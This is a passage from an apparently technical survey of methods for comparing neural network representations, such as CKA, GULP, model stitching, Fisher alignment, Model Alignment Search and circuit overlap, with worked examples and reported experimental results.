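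Each entry of $z$ is a candidate feature. Researchers can compare a feature's values over the inputs with those of a feature elsewhere, instead of comparing whole layers.

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, used this method to follow features through the training of a small image classifier. They trained an SAE with 960 features for each layer at many points in training. To look for a feature in another layer or at another time, they applied its original SAE there and calculated the rank correlation between the feature's old and new values. They also searched the SAE trained for that layer and time for the feature with the highest rank correlation to the original. They used the higher of these two correlations as the final score.

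They compared the results with CKA for one layer after a single epoch. CKA showed one general trend in how similar that layer was to every other layer and epoch, but the layer's individual features followed several different patterns. Over the whole of training, some features stayed in place, some spread across layers, and others moved, mostly towards earlier layers.

A single CKA score can't provide this detail, but it is hard to know how accurate the detail is. Taking the best of up to 960 correlations, and then the higher of two scores, can make unrelated features look related. Training an SAE again on the same activations can also produce different features. Järve and colleagues say that stronger claims would need several random seeds, and they didn't test how the matched features affect the network's output.

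An SAE may also fail to learn the feature that a task needs. Its training minimises the squared reconstruction error, and leaving out a low-variance signal adds little to that error. In the rare-signal example, ignoring the eleventh direction would leave only about 0.1% of the variance unexplained.

### When features share neurons

One reason to use SAEs is that a network may represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Its features then have to share neurons, and two networks with the same features may combine them differently.

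Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show how superposition lowers scores that match individual neurons. If each neuron in one network represents a single feature and each neuron in the other mixes $n$ features equally, the correlation between matched neurons is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features. They also trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Matching SAE features instead of neurons raised the score considerably for 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for 8, perhaps because the two 8-neuron networks had few features in common.

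CKA doesn't match neurons, but superposition affects it too. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, consider two networks that turn the same $n$ features $z$ into $m$ activations, $A_a z$ and $A_b z$, with $m < n$. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then with many inputs:

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\operatorname{tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(G_a^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(G_b^2)}}, \qquad G = A^\top A$$

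The off-diagonal entries of $G$ show how much each pair of features overlaps in the activations. If the entries of $A_a$ and $A_b$ are independent random numbers, CKA is roughly $m/(m+n)$, so two networks with $m = 100$ neurons and the same $n = 1{,}000$ features would score about 0.09. If few enough features are active at once, a suitable decoder can still recover all of them from either network.

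In Liu and colleagues' simulations, CKA even ranked some pairs of networks in the wrong order. Some pairs that shared only part of their features had a higher CKA than a pair with identical features that was more heavily compressed. The effect is probably weaker in practice, because networks trained in similar ways may also arrange their features similarly, a case that Liu and colleagues say their estimate doesn't cover. In pretrained vision and language models, they found higher scores between SAE features than between raw activations, as superposition would predict, though higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate.

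### Other kernels and nearest neighbours

Keeping the whole layer and switching to another of the usual kernels does little to aim the score at the task. These kernels depend on distances or angles between whole activation vectors, and high-variance directions contribute most to both. In the original eleven-direction example, the squared distance between two inputs averages 202, with 200 coming from the ten irrelevant directions and 2 from the task signal. The RBF kernel is a function of this distance, so ruining the task signal barely changes it.

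Nearest-neighbour scores use the same distances. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. Another version, CKNNA, restricts CKA to certain pairs of inputs. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives its formula as:

$$\text{CKNNA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

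Here $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ are the centred similarity matrices, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 if inputs $i$ and $j$ are among each other's nearest neighbours in both networks, and 0 otherwise. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 for every pair, the score is ordinary CKA. Nothing in the formula refers to the task, and in the example the ten irrelevant directions largely determine which inputs are neighbours.

Local scores can still pick up differences that global ones miss. If the largest directions sort the inputs into tight groups, the distances within each group depend on smaller directions, much as they do when all the pictures show dogs. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared video models with language models and found a clear trend with scale in local neighbourhood similarity, but no systematic trend in calibrated global similarity. A local score reacts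 to a particular task only if that task's signal affects which inputs are neighbours.

Switching between global scores may not help either. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues added a training objective to change how a digit classifier's neurons were organised. RSA, CKA and a Procrustes score did not change significantly, although the networks differed in their attribution patterns (which inputs their outputs depended on) and in how their weights were connected.

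A researcher can make a kernel task-aware by building it from the answers. *Insights from Classifying Visual Concepts with Multiple Kernel Learning* (2011) describes one for yes-or-no questions. Each input gets the value $1/n_+$ if the answer is yes and $-1/n_-$ if it is no, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of yes and no inputs, and the similarity of two inputs is the product of their values. CKA between a representation and this kernel measures how closely the representation's overall geometry follows the answers. In the original eleven-direction example, it is $1/\sqrt{1001}$, or about 0.03, for network A and about 0 for network B. The kernel distinguishes the two networks, but A's score is tiny even though A gets every answer right, because the ten irrelevant directions still count in the denominator.

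## Can a measure be built on what a representation lets you predict?

Network A scored only 0.03 against a kernel built from the correct answers, because the ten irrelevant directions still affected the score. Another way to account for the task is to train a decoder on each representation to predict the answer, then compare the two decoders' outputs. CKA averages such comparisons over so many possible targets that one task barely affects the result.

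### CKA as an average over targets

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, start with a list of target values $z$, one for each of the $n$ comparison inputs. For a yes-or-no question, the values could be +1 and −1. A linear decoder multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its outputs are $Xw$. The best weights maximise:

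$$\frac{1}{n}z^\top Xw - \frac{1}{2}w^\top G(X)\,w$$

The first term rewards outputs that follow the target, and the second is a penalty whose form depends on the matrix $G(X)$. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best weights and their outputs:

$$w^* = \frac{1}{n}G(X)^{-1}X^\top z, \qquad Xw^* = K_X z, \qquad K_X = \frac{1}{n}XG(X)^{-1}X^\top$$

The other network's decoder has weights $v^*$ and outputs $K_Y z$. The dot product of the two sets of outputs is the decoding similarity for this target:

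$$\langle Xw^*, Yv^*\rangle = z^\top K_X K_Y z$$

Now let the target be random, with values that have variance 1 and are uncorrelated between inputs. The average decoding similarity is then $\operatorname{tr}(K_XK_Y)$. If $G(X)$ is the identity matrix, $K_X$ is the matrix of dot products from linear CKA divided by $n$, so:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\langle Xw^*, Yv^*\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\langle Xw^*, Xw^*\rangle\;\mathbb{E}\langle Yv^*, Yv^*\rangle}}$$

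If the penalty is instead the covariance matrix $C_X = X^\top X/n$, the decoder is ordinary linear regression and, for layers of equal width, the same ratio is the mean squared canonical correlation. The penalty $C_X + \lambda I$ gives ridge regression, which also discourages large weights.

The eleven-direction example illustrates the average. The trace is a sum over any $n$ perpendicular targets of length 1, so we can choose targets that match the patterns in network A's neurons. CKA's decoder multiplies each of the ten large patterns by 10, the answer pattern by 1 and everything else by 0. When we compare A with itself, the large patterns contribute 100 each and the answer pattern contributes 1, for a total of 1,001. When we compare A with B, which has lost the answer pattern, that pattern contributes 0 and the total falls only to 1,000.

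### Keeping one target

A researcher who knows the task doesn't need to average over decoding targets. With the answer pattern as the only target, the decoding similarity is 1 between A and itself and 0 between A and B. Harvey and colleagues suggest using fixed targets for comparisons guided by a hypothesis, but they don't test the idea.

IOI has many possible answers, so it needs several targets. One could define a target for each name, with one value on prompts where that name is the correct answer and another on the rest. If $K_z = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ describes the chosen set of targets, the average decoding similarity is $\operatorname{tr}(K_XK_zK_Y)$.

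The penalty still matters when the target is fixed. With $G(X) = I$, each neuron's weight is its covariance with the target. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, the ten large neurons in the example have small chance correlations with the answer, and together they add about as much variance to A's decoded signal as the answer does. B's decoder picks up the same chance correlations, so the cosine between the two decoders' outputs is about 0.7, even though B doesn't encode the answer. With linear regression, the cosine is about 0.1, and close to 0 if we fit the decoders on some inputs and compare them on others. The researcher should also report each decoder's accuracy, because two decoders can agree by making the same mistakes.

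Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the targets on which two networks' decoders agree most and least. Neither extreme is a good substitute for agreement on the right target. In the example, the best case is 100 whether A is compared with itself or with B. The worst case is never above 0 when there are more inputs than neurons, because some target can't be decoded.

### GULP

Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, define a distance from the predictions of ridge regression. (The name stands for "GULP is Uniform Linear Probing".) They centre each representation and scale it to a total variance of 1. With $C_{XY} = X^\top Y/n$, the squared distance is:

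$$d_\lambda^2 = \operatorname{tr}(P_X^2) + \operatorname{tr}(P_Y^2) - 2\operatorname{tr}\!\big[(C_X+\lambda I)^{-1}C_{XY}(C_Y+\lambda I)^{-1}C_{XY}^\top\big], \qquad P_X = (C_X+\lambda I)^{-1}C_X$$

and $P_Y$ is the same for $Y$. The parameter $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty. At $\lambda = 0$, GULP is equivalent to CCA apart from its scale. As $\lambda$ grows, low-variance directions count for less, and GULP behaves more like CKA, though without CKA's normalisation.

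Boix-Adserà and colleagues define GULP as a worst case, the largest difference between the two regressions' predictions over all targets of limited size. But their formula gives only an upper bound on this, because its derivation lets the hardest target vary from one input to the next. Harvey and colleagues show that the same formula equals the average squared difference between the decoders' outputs over random targets. In the eleven-direction example with $\lambda = 0$, the squared worst case is 1, while the formula gives 2.

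The table shows the squared GULP distance between A and B as a fraction of the squared distance between two such networks with nothing in common.

| Ridge penalty $\lambda$ | Share of the maximum squared distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.0012 |

The first value equals 1 minus the mean squared canonical correlation, and the last is close to 1 minus CKA. A small penalty makes GULP more sensitive to the lost answer, but GULP would change by the same amount if a useless direction of equal variance had changed instead, because it measures prediction in general rather than prediction on a named task. Small penalties also require more data, since the proven bound on the sampling error grows as $1/\lambda^3$.

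The average over targets also helps explain why CKA and the Procrustes distance disagree. Let $D$ be the average squared difference between the decoders' outputs, $P$ the Procrustes distance between the representations after rescaling by the penalty, and $R$ the participation ratio of $K_X - K_Y$, which estimates how many dimensions the difference occupies. If $K_X$ and $K_Y$ each have trace 1, Harvey and colleagues prove that:

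$$\frac{P^4}{R} \;\le\; D \;\le\; \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{R}$$

If $P^2$ is 1, half its maximum, $D$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 when $R$ is 2, but between 0.01 and 0.03 when $R$ is 100. Many small differences can therefore produce a large Procrustes distance while hardly affecting the average decoder. This fits Ding and colleagues' deletion test on BERT, where the Procrustes distance detected the loss of small components well before CKA did.

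### Tests of GULP

Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared 37 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They gave 5,000 images random numerical labels, fitted a ridge regression to each network's last hidden layer, and measured how much each pair of regressions differed in their predictions on 3,000 other images. For every ridge penalty $\lambda$ tested, GULP with the same $\lambda$ ranked the pairs by this difference more accurately than CKA, CCA or PWCCA. The test suits GULP, because GULP's formula averages over this kind of random target.

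They also tried a real target, the age of a person in a photograph. When the regression's penalty was 1 or $10^{-6}$, GULP with the matching $\lambda$ predicted the differences far better than the other measures. At the two intermediate penalties, GULP with $\lambda = 10^{-2}$ did only about as well as CKA and the Procrustes distance.

The GULP paper repeated some of Ding and colleagues' tests on BERT, and the best $\lambda$ depended on the test. GULP with a large $\lambda$ tracked probe accuracy across layers better than CKA did. On misleading sentence pairs, GULP with a small $\lambda$ did best, along with CCA, PWCCA and the Procrustes distance. No setting of GULP correlated strongly with accuracy on antonyms or numerical reasoning. A researcher therefore has to choose $\lambda$ without knowing which kind of difference will matter.

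GULP's advantage disappeared when the researchers switched to random yes-or-no labels and logistic regression, which predicts the probability of each label. A likely reason is that GULP counts every difference between two decoders' numerical outputs, while a classifier's answer changes only when its output crosses a boundary. This is a serious limitation for language models, which choose the next token with a softmax, the many-option version of logistic regression. Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest extending GULP to logistic regression, but the extended version would have no closed formula.

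### Model stitching

Model stitching replaces the new decoder with part of a trained network. The researcher feeds activations from one network's early layers into another network's later layers through a small trained map, the stitcher. Both networks stay frozen. If the combined network performs well, the first network's representation contains the information that the second network's later layers need.

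*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* relates stitching to information theory. Ordinary mutual information counts everything that a representation $Z$ reveals about an answer $T$, even if extracting it would take an unrealistically powerful decoder. Usable information counts only what a chosen family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ can extract:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid Z)$$

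Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid Z)$ is the lowest average prediction loss that the family can reach with $Z$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest it can reach without it. Let $h_2$ be the second network's later layers, $\mathcal{S}$ the permitted stitchers and $L$ the prediction loss. The paper shows that the usable information in $Z_2$ that $Z_1$ lacks is:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_2 \to T \mid Z_1) = \max\Big(0,\ \inf_{s\in\mathcal{S}} L(h_2\circ s) - L(h_2)\Big)$$

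This is the extra loss caused by stitching. The equality follows almost directly from the choice of $\mathcal{V}$, which contains only $h_2$ with and without a stitcher. It shows that the result depends on what the stitcher can do. A powerful enough stitcher trained on IOI prompts might learn to find the unrepeated name on its own, and we could then infer little about the original networks from its success.

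Stitching can work in one direction and fail in the other. A layer's input can always replace its output if the layer itself is the stitcher, but the layer may have discarded information needed to recover the input from the output. The paper therefore divides the stitched accuracy by the second network's normal accuracy, does the same in the other direction, and keeps the lower ratio.

In the eleven-direction example, stitching B into A lowers accuracy from 100% to 50% with any stitcher, because B's layer no longer contains the answer. The ratio is 0.5. Stitching A into B raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, a ratio of 2. The lower ratio, 0.5, correctly shows the loss that CKA measured as 0.001.

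### Similarity that is sufficient but not necessary

The same paper also measures how well one representation can reconstruct another:

$$S_{\text{rep}}(Z_1\to Z_2) = 1 - \frac{\inf_{\psi\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\lVert Z_2-\psi(Z_1)\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Var}(Z_2)}$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only rotations and reflections, finding the best map is the Procrustes problem. If it contains every linear map plus a constant, the problem is linear regression. Enlarging $\mathcal{V}$ can never lower the score. CKA's connection to this framework is empirical. Among fully connected image classifiers, the reconstruction score with rotation and scaling explained 93.7% of the variation in CKA but only 65.0% in SVCCA. The paper suggests that SVCCA's truncation discards information that the other measures keep.

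The paper's central claim is that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity but not necessary. If each representation can be reconstructed exactly from the other, anything you can predict from one you can also predict from the other. The converse fails because two networks can both keep everything relevant to a task but discard different irrelevant details. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 vision models, stitching almost always preserved over 95% of the accuracy when the reconstruction score was close to 1, but it also often worked when the score was low.

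Representations that are similar for a detailed task are also similar for a coarser one. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 image classes form 20 larger groups, pairs of layers were almost always at least as similar for predicting the groups as for predicting the classes.

"Sufficient" here applies only to a perfect match. Networks A and B each predict 100/101 of the other's variance, a score of 0.990, yet only one encodes the answer. The experiments may look more reassuring than this example because classes often account for much of the variance in an image classifier.

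The proofs also require strong assumptions. The networks must be deterministic, and combining two permitted maps must give another permitted map. For ordinary mutual information, the second network's later layers must make the best possible predictions from its representation, and the stitcher must be able to approximate any function. The experiments stitched only networks of the same broad type and included no transformers.

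One of the proofs also has a gap, because it concludes from equal prediction loss that two representations carry the same information about the answer. Suppose one network's representation contains the answer for the first half of the inputs and marks the rest as unknown, while another's does the same for the second half. Stitching in either direction leaves the average loss unchanged, so it counts as perfect, even though each representation contains answers that the other lacks. Comparing the stitched and original predictions input by input would reveal the difference.

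### Fisher alignment

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, asks whether training a model on one task will help it with another. He compares how the two tasks would change the model's weights. For each example, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and size of the weight change. The Fisher matrix of task $i$ is $F_i = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$, and the Fisher alignment of two tasks is a cosine, like CKA:

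$$A_F(i,j) = \frac{\langle F_i,F_j\rangle_F}{\lVert F_i\rVert_F\,\lVert F_j\rVert_F}$$

For the weights that produce the output scores, the gradient combines the activation vector $a$ entering that layer with the error vector $e$, the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. If $(a,e)$ comes from one task and $(a',e')$ from the other, the numerator is:

$$\langle F_i,F_j\rangle_F = \mathbb{E}\big[(a^\top a')^2(e^\top e')^2\big]$$

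Sweeney proves that a score computed only from activations can't determine Fisher alignment, because it doesn't use the errors. Suppose two tasks share one network and one set of images but use separate sets of output labels. The activations are identical, so an activation-only score gives the pair the same value as a task compared with itself. But each task's errors are nonzero only on its own labels, so $e^\top e'$ is always 0. The alignment between the tasks is therefore 0, while each task's alignment with itself is 1.

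The proof is simple, but it applies to CKA, SVCCA and every other score that uses only activations. It shows that these scores can fail to separate two tasks, not that they usually do. In a vision transformer fine-tuned on several datasets, CKA had a correlation of 0.43 with exact Fisher alignment at the output layer.

For a language model with 128,256 possible tokens, even the error part of the calculation takes about 61 GiB per task. Sweeney's method, FisherSketch, uses random projections to summarise each task in 4,096 numbers. On smaller problems, its estimated alignments had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the exact ones.

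He then used FisherSketch to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B. The task was to pick the best of 24 candidate sources for each of 100 text domains. The best source was the one whose fine-tuned model performed best when tested on that domain.

| Method | Best source chosen | Share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| FisherSketch | 45.7% | 98.44% |
| Activations only | 46.3% | 98.42% |
| Errors only | 41.3% | 97.70% |
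| Random choice | 4.2% | 14.8% |

FisherSketch was no better than activations alone here. (The activation-only method compares uncentred covariance matrices, so it isn't CKA.)

A second test kept the activations fixed. Every prompt ended with "The answer is", and only the pair of answer words varied, such as Yes and No or True and False. The activations just before the answer didn't depend on that pair, so the activation-only score picked the best source 20% of the time, no better than chance. FisherSketch picked it 66.7% of the time, and errors alone 72.2%. This is good evidence that errors can carry information about transfer that activations lack. It is weaker evidence for combining errors with activations, because FisherSketch and errors alone differed by at most three of 54 choices.

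Fisher alignment doesn't test whether a network has kept an ability. Suppose A and B in the eleven-direction example use the same readout, with one output for yes and one for no. B makes many more errors than A, but both networks' errors point along the same line between the two outputs, and the normalisation removes the errors' size. The two networks' activations have the same covariances, and whether B is right is unrelated to its activations. Their Fisher alignment on the question is therefore 1, even though B answers at random. The measure also needs shared outputs and comparable activation coordinates, which separately trained networks generally don't have.

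### Information that a network doesn't use

An answer may be decodable from a representation without affecting what the network does. Network C had the same activations as A, but its readout used the first neuron instead of the eleventh, so it was right only half the time. Every linear decoder gives identical results for A and C. Stitching doesn't reveal the problem either. A stitcher from A to C can move the answer into the neuron that C's readout uses, and a stitcher from C to A can leave the activations unchanged, so the lower of the two ratios is 1.

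Trained networks also contain information they don't use. In Yong, Ong and Chan's unlearning experiment, linear probes still recognised many images of a class that the classifiers never predicted. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, removing the directions used by a probe for correctness barely changed the models' answers.

Harvey and colleagues argue for decoding on the grounds that the next layer can also access information that a linear decoder can extract. They describe decoding accuracy as perhaps an imperfect proxy for a system's function. Their argument is reasonable if the question is what a network could do after a small change to its readout. Even then, decodable information doesn't guarantee that the network could use it, since one of the unlearned classifiers failed to relearn the forgotten class from a few images although a probe could still recognise that class.

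The usable-information framework instead limits the decoder to operations that the network's later layers could plausibly perform. This prevents a powerful decoder from solving the task by itself, but it still misses the change in C, whose answer is linearly decodable but unused. When one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, their activations have roughly the same coordinates, so a researcher can run a stricter test by joining the two without a trained stitcher. Feeding A's activations directly into C's readout gives 50% accuracy, which shows that the readout has changed. This test is close to activation patching.

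Failing to decode an answer can be stronger evidence than succeeding, because a network can't use information that isn't there. But a linear decoder may miss information that later layers extract nonlinearly, and in a transformer the information may be at another token. On an IOI prompt, the correct name reaches the last token only when the Name Movers copy it there, so a decoder applied to that token in an earlier layer could fail even though the circuit is intact.

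DistilGPT-2 usually picks the wrong name on IOI prompts, and a decoder applied to the final residual stream at the last token could help explain why. If the decoder can't recover the right name, the attention heads probably never moved it there in a usable form. If it can, the name is present but the output weights don't favour it. Neither result would show which heads were responsible.

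## Can networks be compared by causes rather than activations?

Within one network, activation patching can show whether the network uses the information in its activations, which a decoder can't. To patch between two networks, a researcher first needs a map from one activation space to the other, because their neurons don't correspond.

### Swapping part of a state

The method for two networks extends one for a single network, called distributed alignment search (DAS), from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS tests whether a network keeps a particular variable, such as a running count, in some part of its activations. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm for the task and picks one of its variables. DAS then learns a rotation $Q$ that gathers this variable into a few coordinates. Let $h^{\text{src}}$ and $h^{\text{trg}}$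 be activations from two runs, the source and the target. An interchange intervention replaces the chosen coordinates of the target with those of the source and rotates back:

$$h' = Q^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q\,h^{\text{trg}} + D\,Q\,h^{\text{src}}\big]$$

Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones at the chosen coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The network continues from $h'$, and the algorithm predicts what the network should now output. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of held-out interventions on which the network's output matches that prediction.

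Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search* (MAS), gives each network its own matrix, so that the source and target can come from different networks $j$ and $i$:

$$h_i' = Q_i^{-1}\big[(I-D_i)\,Q_i\,h_i^{\text{trg}} + D_j\,Q_j\,h_j^{\text{src}}\big]$$

Each $Q$ is a rotation or reflection multiplied by a scale factor. If the networks differ in width, padding with zeros or dropping rows makes the sizes match.

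In Grant's main task, a network reads between 1 and 20 object tokens, then a trigger token. It must then produce one response token per object, followed by an end token. Suppose network 1 has read two objects and network 2 has read five. We move the count from network 2 into network 1 and show network 1 the trigger. If the two networks store counts interchangeably, network 1 should give five responses. A trial is scored as correct only if every predictable token is right.

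The networks' own weights stay frozen. Gradient descent adjusts only the two matrices, using 10,000 interventions, to make the outputs match the predictions. With two networks, the loss is an average over four directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\mathcal{L}(Q_i,Q_j)$$

The two directions within a single network ($i=j$) help restrict the swapped coordinates to information that affects behaviour. Grant reports the IIA of the worst-performing direction, so a map that works only one way gets a low score.

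MAS is equivalent to stitching if it swaps the whole state, and stricter if it swaps less. In gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that carry a single state forward from token to token, MAS and DAS could compress the behaviour into as few as 4 of 128 dimensions, while stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2. Grant's explanation is that a stitcher may use parts of the source state that the source network ignores. It also overwrites the whole target state, so it needs only one adequate state per outcome, regardless of the target's natural variation. MAS also needs fewer matrices for large comparisons. Ten networks require ten, compared with ninety for one-way stitching.

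### What counts as the right output

The result depends on which output the researcher predicts. When MAS transfers everything relevant to behaviour, Grant uses the source network's own output as the prediction. This was harmless in his counting experiments, where every network was over 99.99% accurate, but it would not be harmless for networks A and B in the eleven-direction example.

Networks A and B both read the sign of the eleventh neuron, which holds the answer in A and random noise in B. If we swap that neuron between them, each network outputs what the other would have output, and the IIA is 100%. Network C reads the first neuron, but it could also score 100% with A because a rotation can line up C's first neuron with A's eleventh. If we instead compare the output with the correct answer to the source's question, B and C fail even when each is both source and target, because each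 is right only half the time.

The first version tests whether the states that drive the outputs are interchangeable, and the second tests whether those states carry the task's variable. Someone asking whether fine-tuning destroyed an ability needs the second test.

### Where MAS and CKA disagree

Grant compared MAS with CKA and RSA. His version of CKA rescales every neuron to equal variance and compares inputs by cosine similarity, so it isn't quite linear CKA.

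For two GRUs that differed only in their random seed, MAS transferred behaviour well at both the input embeddings and the hidden state, but RSA was low for the embeddings. The low RSA score was partly due to the rank correlation Grant used, since an ordinary correlation raised the score to nearly its maximum.

CKA and RSA suggested considerable similarity between the hidden states of a GRU and a two-layer transformer, but causal transfer between them was poor. Earlier work by Grant and others explains why. The GRU carries the count forward in its state, while the transformer recomputes it at every step from the earlier tokens, so changing the transformer's state at one token doesn't affect the next step.

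The two networks may well arrange their inputs similarly, as CKA indicates, and the transformer may still encode the count despite the low IIA. A variant, stepwise MAS, swaps the states at every token up to a chosen point, which can transfer information even to a network that recomputes it. MAS results, like CKA results, therefore depend on which tokens the researcher chooses.

MAS can also compare one kind of information at a time. Grant trained GRUs on versions of the task in which the number of responses was the count modulo 4, or the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Using DAS, he found a single count variable in each network, but the counts transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks. He then compared the counting networks with GRUs that did chains of addition and subtraction. The count aligned with the number of operations remaining, but less well with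 the running total. Restricting the totals to 1 to 10, the same range as the number of operations, greatly narrowed this gap but didn't close it, so the range of numbers seems to explain only part of the difference.

The one test on larger models used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fine-tuned to write either toxic or non-toxic text, with three seeds of each. Toxic models transferred better to each other than to non-toxic ones. For non-toxic models, the difference between the two groups was not significant, so the method could help identify a toxic model only by comparing it with models already known to be toxic.

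### Transfer between large language models

Separately trained language models are a harder case. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (August 2026) tested whether an activation state from one model could influence another. Three of the models, Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, are decoder-only, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The fourth, FLAN-T5-base, has an encoder in which tokens attend to both earlier and later tokens.

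He trained a small network to convert a source model's middle-layer activations into those of a target model. He then tested it on 20 held-out questions, checking whether each converted activation vector was closer to the target's real vector for the same question than to its vectors for the other 19.

In the causal test, he gave the target model only the prompt "Answer:" and replaced the last token's activation, halfway through the layers, with the converted state for one of the 20 questions. The model then generated 25 tokens. He computed the target's representation of that text and checked whether its nearest neighbour among the 20 questions was the injected one. As a control, he injected the state for a different question.

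| Source and target | Converted state matches the right question | Generated text matches, right state injected | Generated text matches, wrong state injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 | 5% | not tested | not tested |

Guessing would give 5%. The conversion worked about equally well for all three decoder-only pairs, yet only one showed a causal effect, so a good match between activations didn't guarantee influence on the output. One possible reason is that the converter learned to reproduce activations rather than behaviour. If it reproduced the high-variance directions but missed a low-variance one that Mistral's later layers depend on, it would have the same weakness as CKA.

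The positive result is fragile. Of 30 trials, 7 succeeded, with a corrected p-value of 0.047, and the trials aren't fully independent because they used ten questions with three random seeds each. Even in the successful trials, the output matched the injected question only loosely. Injecting "What is the square of 9?" produced text about the area of a triangle, and a question about bicycle wheels produced text about how many legs animals have. AI agents wrote and ran the experiments under the author's direction, and he notes that their checks don't replace independent review.

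The title's claim about architecture also needs qualifying. Middle-layer CKA was higher among the decoder-only models (0.16 to 0.42) than between them and FLAN-T5 (0.01 to 0.11), and conversion to FLAN-T5 failed. But a nearest-neighbour score didn't separate the two groups, and FLAN-T5 is the only model of its kind in the study. Whether a model is decoder-only can't explain the causal results, because Phi-3 and Mistral both are. Those two models also differ in size, and Phi-3 has had instruction training while this version of Mistral hasn't, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

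*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) takes a steering intervention (a change to the activations that pushes behaviour in a chosen direction) from one model, maps it into another, and measures the effect there. It compares the result with no steering and with an intervention trained directly in the second model, so readers can see how much of the achievable effect the map delivers.

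### Comparing circuits

Another way to compare mechanisms is to find the circuit in each case and compare the circuits. The simplest measure is the Jaccard index, the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit:

$$J(C_1,C_2) = \frac{|C_1\cap C_2|}{|C_1\cup C_2|}$$

Circuit overlap can be measured over components (nodes) or connections (edges), and the two results can differ. Suppose circuit 1 has two parallel routes, a→b→d and a→c→d, while circuit 2 has a single chain, a→b→c→d. Both circuits use all four components, so their node overlap is 1. They share only two of five distinct edges, a→b and c→d, so their edge overlap is 0.4.

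Overlap also treats every edge as equally important. If we delete one edge from a circuit with 100, the Jaccard index with the original is 0.99. But if that edge was the only route to the output, the reduced circuit can't affect the output. Conversely, two circuits that use different backup heads might do the same job with little overlap.

Hanna and colleagues, who had earlier described the greater-than circuit, argued in 2024 that overlap alone is therefore not enough, and that researchers should compare circuits by their faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's behaviour a circuit reproduces when everything outside it is disabled. For example, the IOI circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) takes the problem further and explains that the argument by Hanna and colleagues concerned circuits that different search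 methods find in the same model.

### Different circuits that do the same work

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the model and the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The task is to continue a repeated pattern. The model reads five words, a sixth, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. Each prompt draws all its words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, except in a fifth condition that mixes the bands.

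They used ACDC, a search method that goes through a model's edges one by one, replaces each edge's value with one from a corrupted prompt, and discards the edge if the output barely changes. They ran it three times for each condition in five models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The resulting 75 circuits kept about 3% to 31% of the edges on average, depending on the model.

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger. These differences seem to suggest that the models handle rare and common words differently. To test this, the researchers took the edges found in every condition and added those found for only one band. If the extra edges played a role specific to that band, adding them should have improved results on that band much more than on the others.

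| Pythia model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain on the edges' own band | Accuracy gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The band-specific edges helped the other bands almost as much as their own. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The band-specific edges seem to be interchangeable routes, and small differences between prompts determine which ones the search keeps.

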